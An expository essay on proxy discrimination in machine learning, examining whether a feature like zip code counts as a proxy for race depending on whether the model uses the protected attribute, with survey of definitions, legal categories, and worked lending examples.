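# Proxy discrimination in machine learning: does it matter whether the model uses the protected attribute?

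## What is a proxy, and what does it mean for a model to use a protected attribute?

Proxy discrimination occurs when a decision disadvantages people of one race or sex because it relies on another feature, such as zip code, that tracks race or sex closely. The term is older than machine learning, and Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) explain in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* that it originally described people in the United States who picked a criterion because of its link to a protected group. The best-known case is redlining, in which businesses denied services to residents of neighbourhoods they considered risky because of who lived there. Statistical models can now produce a similar result without anyone intending it. Writers disagree about what the term covers, including whether it matters if the model uses race or sex itself.

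The models at issue find patterns in records of past cases and apply them to new ones. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) gives the example of a spam filter. People label messages as spam or not spam, and the computer finds which characteristics go with each label. A lender can do the same with old loans. The record for each past borrower contains *features* (income, zip code, repayment history) and an *outcome*, Y, which here is whether the borrower defaulted. A model trained on these records takes a new applicant's features and returns a *prediction*, Ŷ, of the outcome. The *protected attribute*, T, is a characteristic such as race or sex on which the decision should not depend. A *candidate proxy*, P, is a feature or combination of features that may stand in for T. Most of these letters come from *What is Proxy Discrimination?*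 (Tschantz, 2022), a survey of earlier definitions.

### Why deleting the attribute does not delete the information

A model trained without the race column can still discriminate by race, because other columns often carry the same information. Such a model is called *blind*, and the policy of deleting the column to prevent discrimination is called *fairness through unawareness*. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) use the term *redundant encodings* for ways of predicting the protected attribute from the remaining features.

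*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) lists discrimination by redundant encoding in its "catalog of evils", directly after open discrimination. Its example is a Facebook profile from which someone has deleted the fields for sex and sexual interest. The deletion hides little, because an informal study had found that the sexual interests of a man's male friends predict his own. An encoding can have a discriminatory effect even if nobody knows about it.

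Datasets vary a good deal in how much they reveal about a protected attribute once it is removed. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, trained classifiers to predict the protected attribute from all the other columns in several standard research datasets. They scored the classifiers by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random member of a group above a random non-member, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.93 for gender in Adult, a dataset for predicting income, but only 0.69 for race in Compas, a dataset on reoffending. Removing gender from Adult therefore hides little information about it, while removing race from Compas hides more.

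People who handle data cannot always see that it encodes a protected attribute. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya et al., 2022) found that deep learning models could detect a patient's race from a chest X-ray. Body-mass index did not explain this, since a model given only that number scored an AUC of 0.55. Ordinary text can also reveal a protected attribute. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo et al., 2026) found that language models could infer ethnicity from the languages listed on anonymised résumés.

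### Capacity and proxy use

Tschantz compares two similar-sounding sentences, "Zip code is a proxy for race in lending" and "The credit scoring model uses zip code as a proxy for race". The first describes a correlation in the world, while the second describes what a particular piece of software does.

Tschantz uses *capacity* for the correlation side, meaning how well P reveals T. Capacity comes in degrees and has no single correct measure. It depends on the population. Tschantz imagines hiring software that is marketed worldwide but most popular in Atlanta, and that uses a feature correlated with the protected attribute in Atlanta but not in Georgia as a whole. Capacity also depends on which other features are available. For example, the language a family speaks at home is a much better guide to whether they are immigrants when one also knows the country they live in.

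A feature's overall correlation with group membership can also hide how much some of its values reveal. If a feature is 0 for everyone outside a group and 1 for only a handful of its members, the correlation may be tiny, yet anyone with a 1 certainly belongs. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026), written at the online lender Upstart, therefore measures a feature by its most revealing value or range of values. It also adjusts the threshold to the size of the group. Under a fixed rule that flags any value at which at least 95% of people belong to the group, a value would have to multiply the odds of membership by 19 for a group that makes up half the population, and by about 614 for a group that makes up 3%.

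Nearly every feature has some capacity to predict a protected attribute, however that capacity is measured. Tschantz concedes that under a purely correlational definition, almost any two interesting variables are proxies for each other, and gives an example of why correlation is not enough. Suppose a model predicts whether a person will develop sickle cell anaemia, partly from a genetic test for the sickle haemoglobin allele. The allele is associated with race, so by correlation alone the test result is a proxy for race. That seems wrong, because the test bears directly on the disease, and the two are more closely related to each other than either is to race. Requiring a stronger correlation does not help, because calling the test a proxy would seem just as odd if its correlation with race were very strong.

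A natural fix is to require *proxy use*, meaning that P must influence the prediction as well as have capacity. Weerts and colleagues illustrate the difference with face recognition. An algorithm could probably predict skin colour from a set of photographs, but a system built on those photographs does not necessarily exploit this to anyone's disadvantage. Under this requirement, features the model does not use no longer count as proxies, but the sickle-cell test still does, because the model plainly uses it.

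Treating any feature that predicts a protected attribute as a proxy can also include too much. In *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) describe a bank that lends in one mostly white zip code and one mostly black one, and refuses loans in another of each kind. Zip code reveals race and determines the decision, but the bank's decisions are unrelated to race. To avoid counting this as proxy use, they require that the quantity the model acts on predict race and that race predict that quantity. They point out that with enough features, almost any protected attribute can be predicted from the whole set, so a one-way rule would find proxy use in most models.

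### Four meanings of "the model uses T"

If capacity and proxy use are not enough to explain why a feature is a proxy *for race* in particular, the model's relation to race itself may help explain it. But people mean at least four things when they say a model "uses" race.

In the plainest sense, a model uses the protected attribute T if it takes T as an input at prediction time. Such a model is called *aware*. For example, an application form asks for race, and the answer goes into the model along with income and zip code.

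T may also be used in training but not when the model runs. Computer scientists call this a disparate learning process, which Tschantz mentions but sets aside. Sharma's method is an example. It uses group membership to find the features that reveal too much and to train a correction for them. Once the model is running, it receives only features that have passed the test or been corrected. A lender could fairly say that this model never considers an applicant's race, though a critic could fairly reply that the model would be different if its developers had not had data on race.

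A model makes *inferred use* of T if T is not among its inputs but it internally computes something equivalent to T from them and acts on the result. A bank's model does this if it sorts zip codes into white and black ones and lends only in the white ones. *Encoding* group membership is a weaker condition, though the two are easily confused. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) says that a model encodes group membership if an observer can recover it, better than by chance, from the model's internal representation of a case. A medical model could meet that condition while representing only symptoms, because the symptoms are more common in one group. Encoding and use are hard to tell apart in practice, and *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023)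 describes it as unclear how to establish that a model really uses what it encodes.

In the broadest sense, a model uses a protected attribute if the attribute causally affects its predictions. Race or sex affects people's lives, which shape the features the model uses to make a prediction. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla et al., 2017) draws such chains as graphs with arrows from cause to effect. One of its examples is college admission at Berkeley, where women had a lower overall admission rate than men because they applied to more competitive departments. Within departments, women's admission rate was slightly higher, but gender still affected admission through the choice of department. By this standard, a great many models depend on a protected attribute even when it is not one of their inputs.

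One trait can predict another even when neither causes the other. Tschantz cites an employer that wants to avoid workers with expensive healthcare and looks for applicants who are willing to gather shopping carts. This willingness and low medical bills don't cause each other, but good health contributes to both, so the employer can infer one from the other.

### Two tests of use

Two formal tests make these ideas more precise. The simpler one changes one input and holds the others fixed. Datta and colleagues call an input *influential* if this changes the output in at least one case; in symbols, f(x₁, y) ≠ f(x₂, y) for some values x₁ and x₂ of the input and some setting y of the rest. An auditor who can run the model can try this without knowing anything about how the data were generated. But the test only applies to the model's inputs, so race can never count as influential in a blind model,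 which doesn't take race as an input.

The other test looks at the *total effect* of an intervention. Kilbertus and colleagues write do(P = p) for setting P to the value p for everyone, whatever would have determined it otherwise, and letting all the consequences of P change with it. On their definition a model is free of proxy discrimination through P if the distribution of predictions is the same whichever value one sets:

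Pr(Ŷ | do(P = p)) = Pr(Ŷ | do(P = p′)) for all p and p′.

Intervening on the zip code is different from comparing people who already live in different zip codes. Those people differ in many other ways, and the intervention leaves out any difference that the zip code did not cause.

The two tests can give different results. Weerts and colleagues imagine a model that ranks applicants for a programming job, with a large weight on years of programming experience and almost none on the subject of the applicant's degree. Changing only the degree barely changes the score. But software engineering students start programming earlier, so if everyone had taken that degree, applicants would have more experience and higher scores. The degree therefore has a negligible direct influence but a considerable total effect. The reverse is also possible. If a score is the sum of P and a second feature, and each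 unit of P lowers the second feature by one unit, then P has a direct influence but no total effect.

The total effect is closer to what people usually care about, but it is harder to establish because someone has to supply and defend a causal graph. Applying it to T directly is harder still, because, as Kilbertus and colleagues note, an intervention on a person's race or gender is difficult even to conceive and impossible to carry out in a randomised trial. They intervene on proxies instead, such as names or the languages people speak at home.

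### A loan example and two legal categories

A small invented population lets us compare the rival views on the same numbers. It has two groups of equal size, group 1 and group 0, and T records which group a person belongs to. In group 1, 80% of people live in zip code B, compared with 20% in group 0. Everyone else lives in zip code A. The probability that a borrower defaults is 0.08, plus 0.04 for anyone who lives in B, plus 0.06 for anyone in group 1. A lender can see the zip code and may or may not see the group. Zip code helps predict default within each group, and it also helps predict which group a person belongs to. How much weight a model gives zip code depends on whether the model also has T.

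The law sorts such cases into two categories. The first is *direct discrimination*, which the Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000) defines, for race and ethnic origin, as treating one person less favourably on those grounds than another would be treated in a comparable situation. The nearest American concept is *disparate treatment*, but *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) points out that disparate treatment requires discriminatory intent and direct discrimination does not.

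*Indirect discrimination* occurs when an apparently neutral rule or practice puts members of a group at a particular disadvantage and is not objectively justified. To be justified, it must pursue a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The American counterpart is *disparate impact*, which the U.S. Supreme Court described in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) as disproportionate harm to minorities from a policy that is not intended to discriminate.

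A proxy is hard to place in these categories because a zip code is neutral on its face but may stand in for race. There are three possible views on whether the zip code's status as a proxy depends on the lender's model using T. The first is that the model must not use T, because a stand-in has no role when the thing it stands in for is present. The second is that the use of T is irrelevant, so adding race to the model or removing it cannot by itself change whether the zip code is a proxy. The third is that the model must use T, at least by inferring it from other data, because otherwise it has only treated people differently by where they live.

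## Must the protected attribute be left out for a feature to count as a proxy?

On one view, zip code can be a proxy for race only in a model that does not use race. Tschantz calls this condition *target unused*, where the "target" is the protected attribute. It is one of seven relations that Tschantz identified in earlier writing on proxies. Four link two things directly, such as the zip code and the prediction. The other three are "second-order", meaning that one relation brings about another.

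| Relation | What has to be true | In a lending model |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity | P reveals T | Zip code is a good guide to race |
| Proxy use | P influences Ŷ | A different zip code would change the score |
| Target unused | T does not influence Ŷ | The model does not use race |
| Bottom-line impact | Ŷ ends up associated with T | Scores differ by race |
| Consequential use | The use of P brings about the bottom-line impact | Scores differ by race because the model uses zip code |
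| Capacity-induced use | P's capacity brings about its use | The model uses zip code because zip code tracks race |
| Substitution | The absence of T brings about the use of P | The model uses zip code because it does not use race |

Tschantz does not give the seven relations equal weight. Without some capacity, P is not a proxy at all, and there is generally no proxy *discrimination* without proxy use. The other five are optional, though each makes the label more fitting. Tschantz justifies target unused only briefly, saying it is "less clear" that P should count as a proxy for T if the model can use T directly. A case with all seven relations might be the quintessential one. A model that acts on T can have at most five, because it fails target unused, and substitution requires target unused.

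Unlike the simpler relations, the second-order relations capture whether a model's use of a feature contributes to the difference in its scores by race. A model may use zip code and give scores that differ by race, even though the difference comes entirely from another feature. Tschantz suggests an experiment in which an auditor scores one batch of datasets normally and a second batch with the zip codes deleted or replaced by an average value, then checks whether scores correlate with race less often in the second batch. The result may depend on how the auditor removes the zip codes.

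The target-unused condition only works if "use" has a narrow meaning. If any causal effect of race on the predictions counted as use, a blind model that relies on zip code would be using race, and zip code could not be a proxy for it. Datta and colleagues look inside models for quantities equivalent to T. If relying on such a quantity also counted as using T, then the more exactly a combination of features reproduced race, the less it could be a proxy for race. Defenders of the condition must therefore take "unused" to mean that T is not an input, or that changing this input never changes the prediction.

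### Why a stand-in seems to need an absence

In ordinary English, a proxy acts for someone who is absent, as when a shareholder who can't attend a meeting appoints someone else to vote. Weerts and colleagues likewise say that in proxy discrimination, a neutral-looking feature is used as a "stand-in" for a protected characteristic. If the model already has race as an input, zip code seems to have nothing to stand in for.

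This argument suits some uses of "proxy" better than others. "Zip code is a proxy for race in lending" could be true even if no lender had ever built a model, so nothing a lender does with race can make it false. But Tschantz reads "The credit scoring model uses zip code as a proxy for race" as emphasising that the model uses zip code in the place of race. A model that also uses race has not obviously replaced it with anything. One can therefore agree that zip code is a proxy for race in every segregated city and still deny that a model uses zip code as a proxy when race is also an input.

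Many discussions of proxies also start from a model without the protected attribute. Tschantz quotes a 2016 interview with Cathy O'Neil, the mathematician who wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*. O'Neil imagines people who decide "let's not use race" and then have to ask whether they should use zip code, which she calls a proxy for race. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a bank whose training data has no information about skin colour, and which learns that people from a certain postcode tend to default. Fagan's *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions* describes a lending algorithm that ignores race but turns down people who went to a particular high school, and a promotion algorithm that ignores sex but penalises employees for taking paternity leave.

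O'Neil also seems to accept the general idea. In WNYC Studios' *Biased Algorithms, Biased World*, the interviewer suggests that people turn to proxies when they "can't actually use the real thing", and O'Neil agrees. However, the "real thing" in that exchange is an athlete's behaviour in the league, which a model might be trying to predict, rather than a protected attribute that somebody has ruled out. The exchange is good evidence of how people use the word "proxy" in general, but weaker evidence about proxies for race.

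Whether the protected attribute is left out also matters for a causal reason. Gamal (2026), in *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, writes that when a developer withholds relevant data, an algorithm may "seek out" proxies for it. This requires no intention, since an algorithm trained without race may rely more heavily on features that correlate with it. On this account, the developer's decision to leave race out partly explains why the model relies so heavily on zip code.

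Another argument is that when a model scores people lower because of their race, a charge of proxy discrimination is redundant, because the model is already open to the charge of direct discrimination, which is usually more serious. The charge of proxy discrimination seems most useful where nobody has mentioned race. Gamal discusses an example, the US Supreme Court case *Rice v. Cayetano*. Hawai'i let people vote for the trustees of a state agency only if they had ancestors living in the islands in 1778. The law did not refer to race, but the Court held that the state had used ancestry as a proxy for it, which brought the rule under the Fifteenth Amendment's ban on states restricting voting on account of race. The Court would not have needed the idea of a proxy if the law had named a race.

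One can try to use capacity to derive the condition that T must be left out, because a feature's capacity can depend on which other features are available. If the model already receives an applicant's race (T), zip code (P) adds no information about it. P's capacity relative to the model's other inputs is then zero, so P cannot be a proxy. This argument assumes that capacity should be measured relative to the other inputs, a choice Tschantz leaves open. It also gives the same result for a model that receives T but hardly uses it, which is a problem.

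### Why the condition looks too strict

According to Gamal, so many discussions begin with a blind model because American law treats explicit racial classifications with great suspicion, so programmers almost always exclude race from their models. Writers on proxies have therefore mostly discussed blind models, but this doesn't mean they thought a feature could be a proxy only if the model left out T.

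O'Neil's remark can be read in this way too. She says that zip code is a proxy for race "in our segregated society", so segregation makes it a proxy, and a city stays just as segregated if a lender adds race to its model. Tschantz cites the remark twice, as an example of starting from a model without T and as an example of calling any correlated feature a proxy. Both readings are fair. The decision not to use race may only have prompted her question about zip codes.

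Other writers do not mention whether T is present. Tschantz's main example is a 2016 article by Keith Kirkpatrick in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine. Kirkpatrick says that algorithms for job listings and credit offers may be inadvertently biased because they sometimes use household income and postal codes, which "can be proxies for race". He doesn't say whether those algorithms also use race. Tschantz takes this as a reason not to require that T be left out, but it is weak evidence, since someone who assumed that race was excluded might have written the same sentence. Explicit definitions are better evidence, because one would expect them to include any such requirement. Ceccon and colleagues define proxies simply as features that correlate with protected attributes. Yang and Dobbie, who teach law and public policy at Harvard, propose statistical methods for removing both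 the "direct and proxy effects of race". They treat these as separate effects, and their description allows one algorithm to have both.

A bigger problem is that the condition would be easy to evade. Suppose a lender's model adds 4 points to an applicant's risk score for living in zip code B, where most residents belong to group 1. The lender then adds a second term, worth 0.001 points, for belonging to group 1. The model now uses T, because changing an applicant's group changes the score. The new term affects almost no loan decisions, and living in zip code B still adds 4 points, but under the condition zip code no longer counts as a proxy.

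A defender can reply that the lender would only be exchanging one accusation for a worse one. That is probably true in the United States, but it is less clear elsewhere. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (2024) explains that UK law does not generally ban knowing or considering a protected characteristic, and that using one risks direct discrimination only where it results in less favourable treatment. Suppose the lender *subtracts* the thousandth of a point for members of group 1. They can hardly complain that the model's use of T has harmed them. If the condition is right, they cannot call zip code a proxy either, although the 4 points still count against most of them.

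This also weakens the argument that a second charge is redundant. The second charge is redundant only if the direct use of T accounts for the harm, but a model could use T harmlessly, or even to a group's benefit, and cause all its harm through P.

A better reply is to ignore trivial weights and count T as used only if it has a substantial influence. But any cut-off would be arbitrary, and a small change in the weight on one feature could still change whether another counts as a proxy. The defender could instead make the condition a matter of degree, so that P is a proxy to the extent that it has the influence T would otherwise have had. This view is more attractive, but it replaces the target-unused condition with substitution, because it depends on how the use of P responds to the absence of T.

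### Replacing the attribute and revealing it

Substitution is easy to confuse with capacity-induced use. When a lender's model loses access to race and begins to rely on zip code, both usually occur, since the model uses zip code both because race is missing and because zip code tracks race. Tschantz gives two examples in which one occurs without the other.

In the example of substitution alone, P and T both help to predict Y but are unrelated to each other. Either feature is enough for the model to reach the accuracy it needs, but P costs more. The model will therefore use T if that is allowed and P otherwise.

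Suppose a driver's chance of making a car insurance claim is 5%, plus 5 percentage points for men and 5 points for people who often drive at night, and that half of the men and half of the women often drive at night. An insurer that knows only a driver's sex can sort people into groups with a 7.5% and a 12.5% chance of a claim, and one that knows only whether they often drive at night can do the same. Sex costs nothing to record, whereas night driving requires a tracking device in the car. An insurer that is content with this much accuracy will therefore use sex where the law allows it, and pay for tracking devices only where the law doesn't.

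Night driving has replaced sex in the insurer's model, but it would be strange to call it a proxy for sex, because it reveals nothing about whether a driver is a man or a woman. A ban on using sex is presumably meant to push insurers towards this kind of information. A "stand-in" for T can be a feature that replaces T in predicting the outcome, or one that represents T. The argument from the ordinary meaning of "proxy" switches from the first meaning to the second.

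In the other example, P is correlated with T, and T with Y. The learning algorithm uses every allowed feature that correlates with Y. Tschantz suggests ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum of the features with a penalty for large weights. It tends to spread weight over correlated features rather than give it all to the best one. Such an algorithm uses P because P is correlated with T, even if T is also available.

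A small calculation bears this out. Put T and P on the same scale, with mean 0 and variance 1, and let ρ be the correlation between them. Let the outcome simply equal T, so that P is useless to anyone who knows T. Ridge regression chooses the weights w_T and w_P that minimise the average squared error plus λ(w_T² + w_P²), where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is

w_T = (1 + λ − ρ²) / ((1 + λ)² − ρ²) and w_P = λρ / ((1 + λ)² − ρ²).

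With no penalty (λ = 0), T gets a weight of 1 and P gets 0. With ρ = 0.8 and λ = 0.5, T gets about 0.53 and P about 0.25. If P were uncorrelated with T (ρ = 0), its weight would be 0 again. The aware model therefore uses P only because P is correlated with T, and it uses T at the same time. Tschantz says of such models that this "sounds like a reasonably strong case for proxy discrimination", and P has no other apparent role in this one.

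With the same numbers, Tschantz's claim that there is no substitution here holds if substitution means that P enters the model only when T is missing, since P is in the model either way, as Tschantz says. But if the algorithm has no access to T, the weight on P is ρ/(1 + λ), or about 0.53, which is slightly more than double its weight when T is available. If substitution includes this increase, there is a good deal of it.

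A defender of the condition could still try to explain the 0.25. The penalty holds T's weight well below 1 and P makes up some of the shortfall, so perhaps P is standing in for the part of T that the algorithm could not use. This explanation keeps the idea that a stand-in fills a gap, but it allows P to be a proxy in a model that uses T, which the condition was supposed to rule out.

The target-unused condition also fails to rule out some cases that it might be expected to. A model that uses the sickle-cell test but not race meets the capacity, proxy use and target-unused conditions, even though it would rely on the test just as much if race were available. Every blind model meets the target-unused condition, whatever its reasons for relying on a feature.

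### One model, different decisions

So far the condition has applied to a whole model, which either uses T or does not. Sonna and Grastien (2025) apply it to single decisions in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*. Their example comes from the German Credit dataset, a standard set of loan records. A model classifies applicants as good or bad credit risks using ten yes-or-no features, including gender.

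They start from the *abductive explanation* of a decision, which is a set of facts about the applicant that guarantees the decision whatever the applicant's other features are. Every fact in the set is needed for the guarantee. An explanation is a "factor of proxy discrimination" if it leaves out the protected attribute and yet everyone it fits has the same value of that attribute. They imagine an applicant called Yahya whom the model rates as a good risk. The explanation consists of his age, his savings, the duration of his last credit, and the facts that he is single and is borrowing for a car. It leaves out gender, but the dataset contains no single woman borrowing for a car, so the explanation fits only men.

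Single women do borrow to buy cars, so this regularity is specific to the dataset, and the finding of proxy discrimination is only as reliable as the regularity. Sonna and Grastien require gender to be absent from the explanation of Yahya's decision, but it is still an input to the model, which may use it directly when assessing someone else.

It seems better to apply the target-unused condition to each decision than to the whole model. Suppose a loan application has an optional question about race, and the model uses the answer if there is one and relies on zip code if there isn't. Applied to the whole model, the condition implies that zip code is not a proxy for race in any decision, because the model uses race. But for people who skip the question, zip code stands in for the missing answer, which is what defenders of the condition mean by a proxy. Applying the condition to each decision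 counts zip code as a proxy for those people, and keeps the idea that a stand-in replaces something absent.

Even in this form, the condition can depend on a difference between rules that affects no real applicant. One lender might approve everyone who is single and borrowing for a car, while another also requires them to be male. If no single woman ever applies for a car loan, the two rules produce identical decisions for every real applicant, though only the second uses gender. Sonna and Grastien prove that such a pair can be constructed whenever what is known about a population allows one feature to serve as a proxy for another. They conclude that asking whether a decision would change if only the protected attribute changed is not enough.

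Someone who thinks that the use of T matters can answer that the two rules are not really equivalent. The first lender will approve the first single woman who applies for a car loan, and the second will refuse her. The second lender's use of gender may also reveal something about its intent. These are good reasons to object to the second rule, but they don't show that the marital-status and car-loan questions are less of a proxy under it.

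### Where the disagreement changes a verdict

Some of this dispute is about words. Suppose a model uses race to a group's disadvantage and also uses zip code because it tracks race. Someone who thinks a proxy requires leaving the protected attribute out will call this direct discrimination made worse by a correlated feature, while an opponent will call it both direct discrimination and proxy discrimination. If both would remove race and then examine zip code closely, they disagree about very little. A Finnish tribunal has ruled on a real model of this kind, a lender's scoring system that used applicants' sex as well as where they lived.

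The disagreement matters in practice when someone acts on the label alone. Suppose an auditor must list the proxies in a lender's model. Under the target-unused condition, the list for an aware model is empty. If the lender then deletes the race term and leaves the other weights alone, zip code goes on the list, although the model uses it exactly as before. An auditor who considers the use of T irrelevant would have listed zip code from the start, and the lender would have known that deleting race would not be enough.

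Many lenders also judge features before there is a model. Sharma cites research which found that institutions keep "green and yellow and red lists for variables". The target-unused condition can't apply to such a list, because no model exists yet that could use T or omit it. Sharma prefers to test features this way, and so objects to a Federal Reserve definition that ties a feature's status to a particular prediction task. Under that definition, a proxy is a feature that predicts the outcome only through its association with a group. The definition still doesn't require the model to leave the group out.

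Tschantz collects several explanations of what is wrong with proxy discrimination, and they differ in how much the presence of T matters. The legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz, who define proxy discrimination as capacity-induced use, stress that it can produce the same outcomes that a ban on using T was meant to prevent. On that view, it doesn't matter whether T is also in the model. Westreich and Grimmelmann argue that an employer must not do indirectly what it could not do directly. Although a firm that uses race openly is not hiding that use, it can still get round the rule with another feature, so this argument doesn't require T to be left out either. Alexander and Cole give the best reason for keeping the cases apart. They think the law forbids even accurate generalisations about race partly because the overt use of race reinforces negative attitudes. A hidden proxy does not have that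 effect, so on their account an aware model can do a kind of harm that a blind one doesn't. That is a reason to judge the open use of T separately, but it doesn't settle whether P is a proxy.

Tschantz concludes that no set of the seven relations is clearly necessary and sufficient for proxy discrimination, and that the term covers a cluster of related concerns. The label fits better when more of the relations hold, when they hold more strongly, and when the attributes involved are more sensitive, but there is no firm cut-off. Tschantz doubts that researchers should try to define proxy discrimination exactly and eliminate it, because they would have to choose between an artificially narrow definition, which would deserve another name, and one that forbids almost all classification.

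The cluster view explains why both sides of the dispute can sound right. A blind lender's use of zip code is a more typical case than an aware lender's. But the view doesn't help with borderline cases, and counting relations would be a poor way to decide them. In a blind model, the sickle-cell test can have five relations: capacity, use, target unused, bottom-line impact and consequential use. The aware ridge model can also have five, with capacity-induced use in place of target unused. Most people would probably call P a proxy in the ridge model but not in the sickle-cell one, and the relevant difference is why the model uses P.

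Weerts and colleagues simplify the framework to two primary elements, capacity and use. They treat the reason a feature acts as a proxy as a further qualification that some authors add. They do not require the protected attribute, T, to be absent, and that seems right. The argument from the meaning of "stand-in" shows at most that a proxy substitutes for T, the redundancy argument fails when T does no harm, and American law more simply explains the habit of starting with blind models.

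The table below applies the three views to four cases. It assumes that every view requires P to be used *because* it tracks T. If capacity and use were enough, the sickle-cell test would count as a proxy in a blind model on the first two views, and in an aware model on the view that the use of T is irrelevant.

| Case | "The model must not use T" | "The use of T is irrelevant" | "The model must use T, at least by inferring it" |
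|---|---|---|---|
| The model does not use T, and uses P because it tracks T (a blind lender and zip code) | Proxy | Proxy | Proxy only if the model in effect works out T |
| The model does not use T, and uses P for another reason (a blind medical model and the sickle-cell test) | Not a proxy | Not a proxy | Not a proxy |
| The model uses T, and also uses P because it tracks T (the aware ridge model) | Not a proxy; any charge concerns T itself | Proxy | Proxy |
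| The model uses T, and uses P for another reason (an aware medical model and the sickle-cell test) | Not a proxy | Not a proxy | Not a proxy |

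## Does a model use the protected attribute if it works it out from other data?

Suppose a lender deletes the race column from its data and adds a line of code that works out each applicant's race from their zip code. If that line is always right, every applicant gets the same decision as before. It would be odd to say that the old model used race and the new one doesn't. This is the main argument for treating inferred use like explicit use. Inferred use also matters in law, since Weerts and colleagues class discrimination as direct if a model uses its capacity to reveal a protected attribute, and indirect if it merely has that capacity.

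Datta and colleagues turned the argument into a definition that software can check. They do not use the older sense of "proxy", found in statistics and some American legal writing, of a stand-in for something hard to observe. Under their definition, zip code can be a proxy for race whether or not the model also receives race as an input.

### Splitting a program in two

The definition applies to the program that computes the prediction. An auditor picks out one intermediate calculation, p₁, and treats the rest of the program, p₂, as a second program that receives the result of p₁ as an extra input:

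p(x) = p₂(x, p₁(x)).

In a loan program, p₁ might be a test of whether the applicant lives in certain zip codes, and p₂ the rule that turns the answer into a decision. The program has proxy use of T if it contains at least one p₁ that meets two conditions. First, changing the result of p₁ while holding the applicant's other data fixed must change the decision in at least one case. Second, the result, U, must be a *perfect proxy* for T, meaning that each determines the other through functions f and g such that Pr(T = f(U)) = 1 and Pr(U = g(T)) = 1. This definition is stricter than the earlier one, which required only influence and some capacity.

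Tschantz illustrates the two-way condition with a gym that has separate locker rooms for men and women. A customer's sex and locker room each reveal the other, so the locker room is a perfect proxy. The customer's locker number also reveals their sex, but their sex doesn't reveal the number, because each room has many lockers. Tschantz notes that it may seem counterintuitive to deny that the number is a proxy, since a proxy is meant to predict the protected attribute, not the reverse. Datta and colleagues replied that a program can compute a proxy from the number by looking up which room the locker is in. A program that uses locker numbers only to schedule repairs doesn't compute this.

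Datta and colleagues apply the definition to four small decision trees for home loans. In their simplified example, all applicants from zip codes w₁ and w₂ are white, and all applicants from b₁ and b₂ are black. Applicants also have either high or low interest in a loan, and their level of interest is unrelated to race.

| Tree | Who gets a loan | Do approval rates differ by race? | Proxy use of race? |
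|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit use | White applicants | Yes | Yes |
| Inferred use | Applicants in w₁ and w₂ | Yes | Yes |
| No use | Applicants in w₁ and b₁ | No | No |
| Masked use | Interested applicants in w₁ and w₂, uninterested applicants in b₁ and b₂ | No | Yes |

The bank with the masked tree hides its use of race by offering loans to people who are unlikely to accept them. In the paper's wording, it lends to the white population and also to people with little interest. White applicants would still be approved at a higher rate under that rule, so the bank must also turn some of them away for the rates to match. In the table's version, it refuses uninterested applicants in the white zip codes, and half of each group is assumed to be interested. The bank then approves half of the white applicants and half of the black ones, but no black applicant who wants a loan gets one.

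An auditor who compared approval rates by race would see no difference between the harmless tree and the masked one. But only the masked tree contains a test of whether the zip code is white or black, and changing the result of that test changes the decision.

Someone still has to judge whether a proxy use is wrong. Datta and colleagues leave this to a "normative judgment oracle", in practice a person who reviews each calculation the software finds and might, for example, excuse one on grounds of business necessity. In a companion paper, *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) describe a model that predicts which secondary school students will get poor grades. The model uses study time, which is associated with drinking alcohol. The researchers judge this acceptable because study time is clearly relevant to grades.

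The sickle-cell test would presumably go to the same reviewer, because the definition ignores why a calculation is useful. Tschantz makes a similar point about the gym. If a program uses a customer's locker room to predict which exit they will take, that counts as proxy use of sex, even though the obvious reason the prediction works is the room's location.

### The protected attribute as its own proxy

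On this definition, race is a proxy for itself, because it predicts itself perfectly in both directions. A model that takes race as an input and whose output depends on it is the simplest case of proxy use, with the race column as the intermediate calculation.

The auditor assesses each calculation separately, so adding race as an input does not by itself change the verdict on other features. The verdict on a zip-code test depends on how closely the test tracks race and whether it influences the decision. The first depends on where people live, and the second on the rest of the program. Adding race can therefore change the verdict only by changing the test's influence, for instance if the new program ignores zip code whenever an applicant's race is available. A lender gains nothing by adding a trivial term for group membership, because that term is another instance of proxy use and leaves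 the verdict on zip code unchanged.

Datta and colleagues agree in one respect with those who think the use of T is irrelevant, since whether zip code is a proxy does not depend on the presence of the race column. But they also require the model to act on something equivalent to race, which is close to the view that a model must use T at least by inferring it.

### Measuring imperfect proxies

Few real proxies are perfect, and a calculation that affects one decision in a million hardly matters. Datta and colleagues therefore replace both conditions with scores between 0 and 1, and let the auditor choose a threshold for each. The score for association is *normalized mutual information*:

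d(U, T) = 1 − [H(U | T) + H(T | U)] / H(U, T).

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty. H(T | U) is the uncertainty about T that remains after learning U, and H(U, T) is the uncertainty about the pair. The score is 1 if U and T determine each other and 0 if they are independent. To measure influence, the software replaces one person's intermediate result with that of another randomly chosen person and records how often the decision changes.

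In the invented loan population, zip code predicts an applicant's group with 80% accuracy. The uncertainty about group that remains once zip code is known is −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2, or about 0.722 bits. The uncertainty about zip code given group is the same, so the two add up to 1.444 bits. The uncertainty about the pair is 1.722 bits. The association is therefore 1 − 1.444/1.722, or about 0.16, which is low for a feature with 80% accuracy. If a blind lender refused everyone in zip code B, the influence of zip code would be 0.5, because half of the random replacements would come from the other zip code and change the decision.

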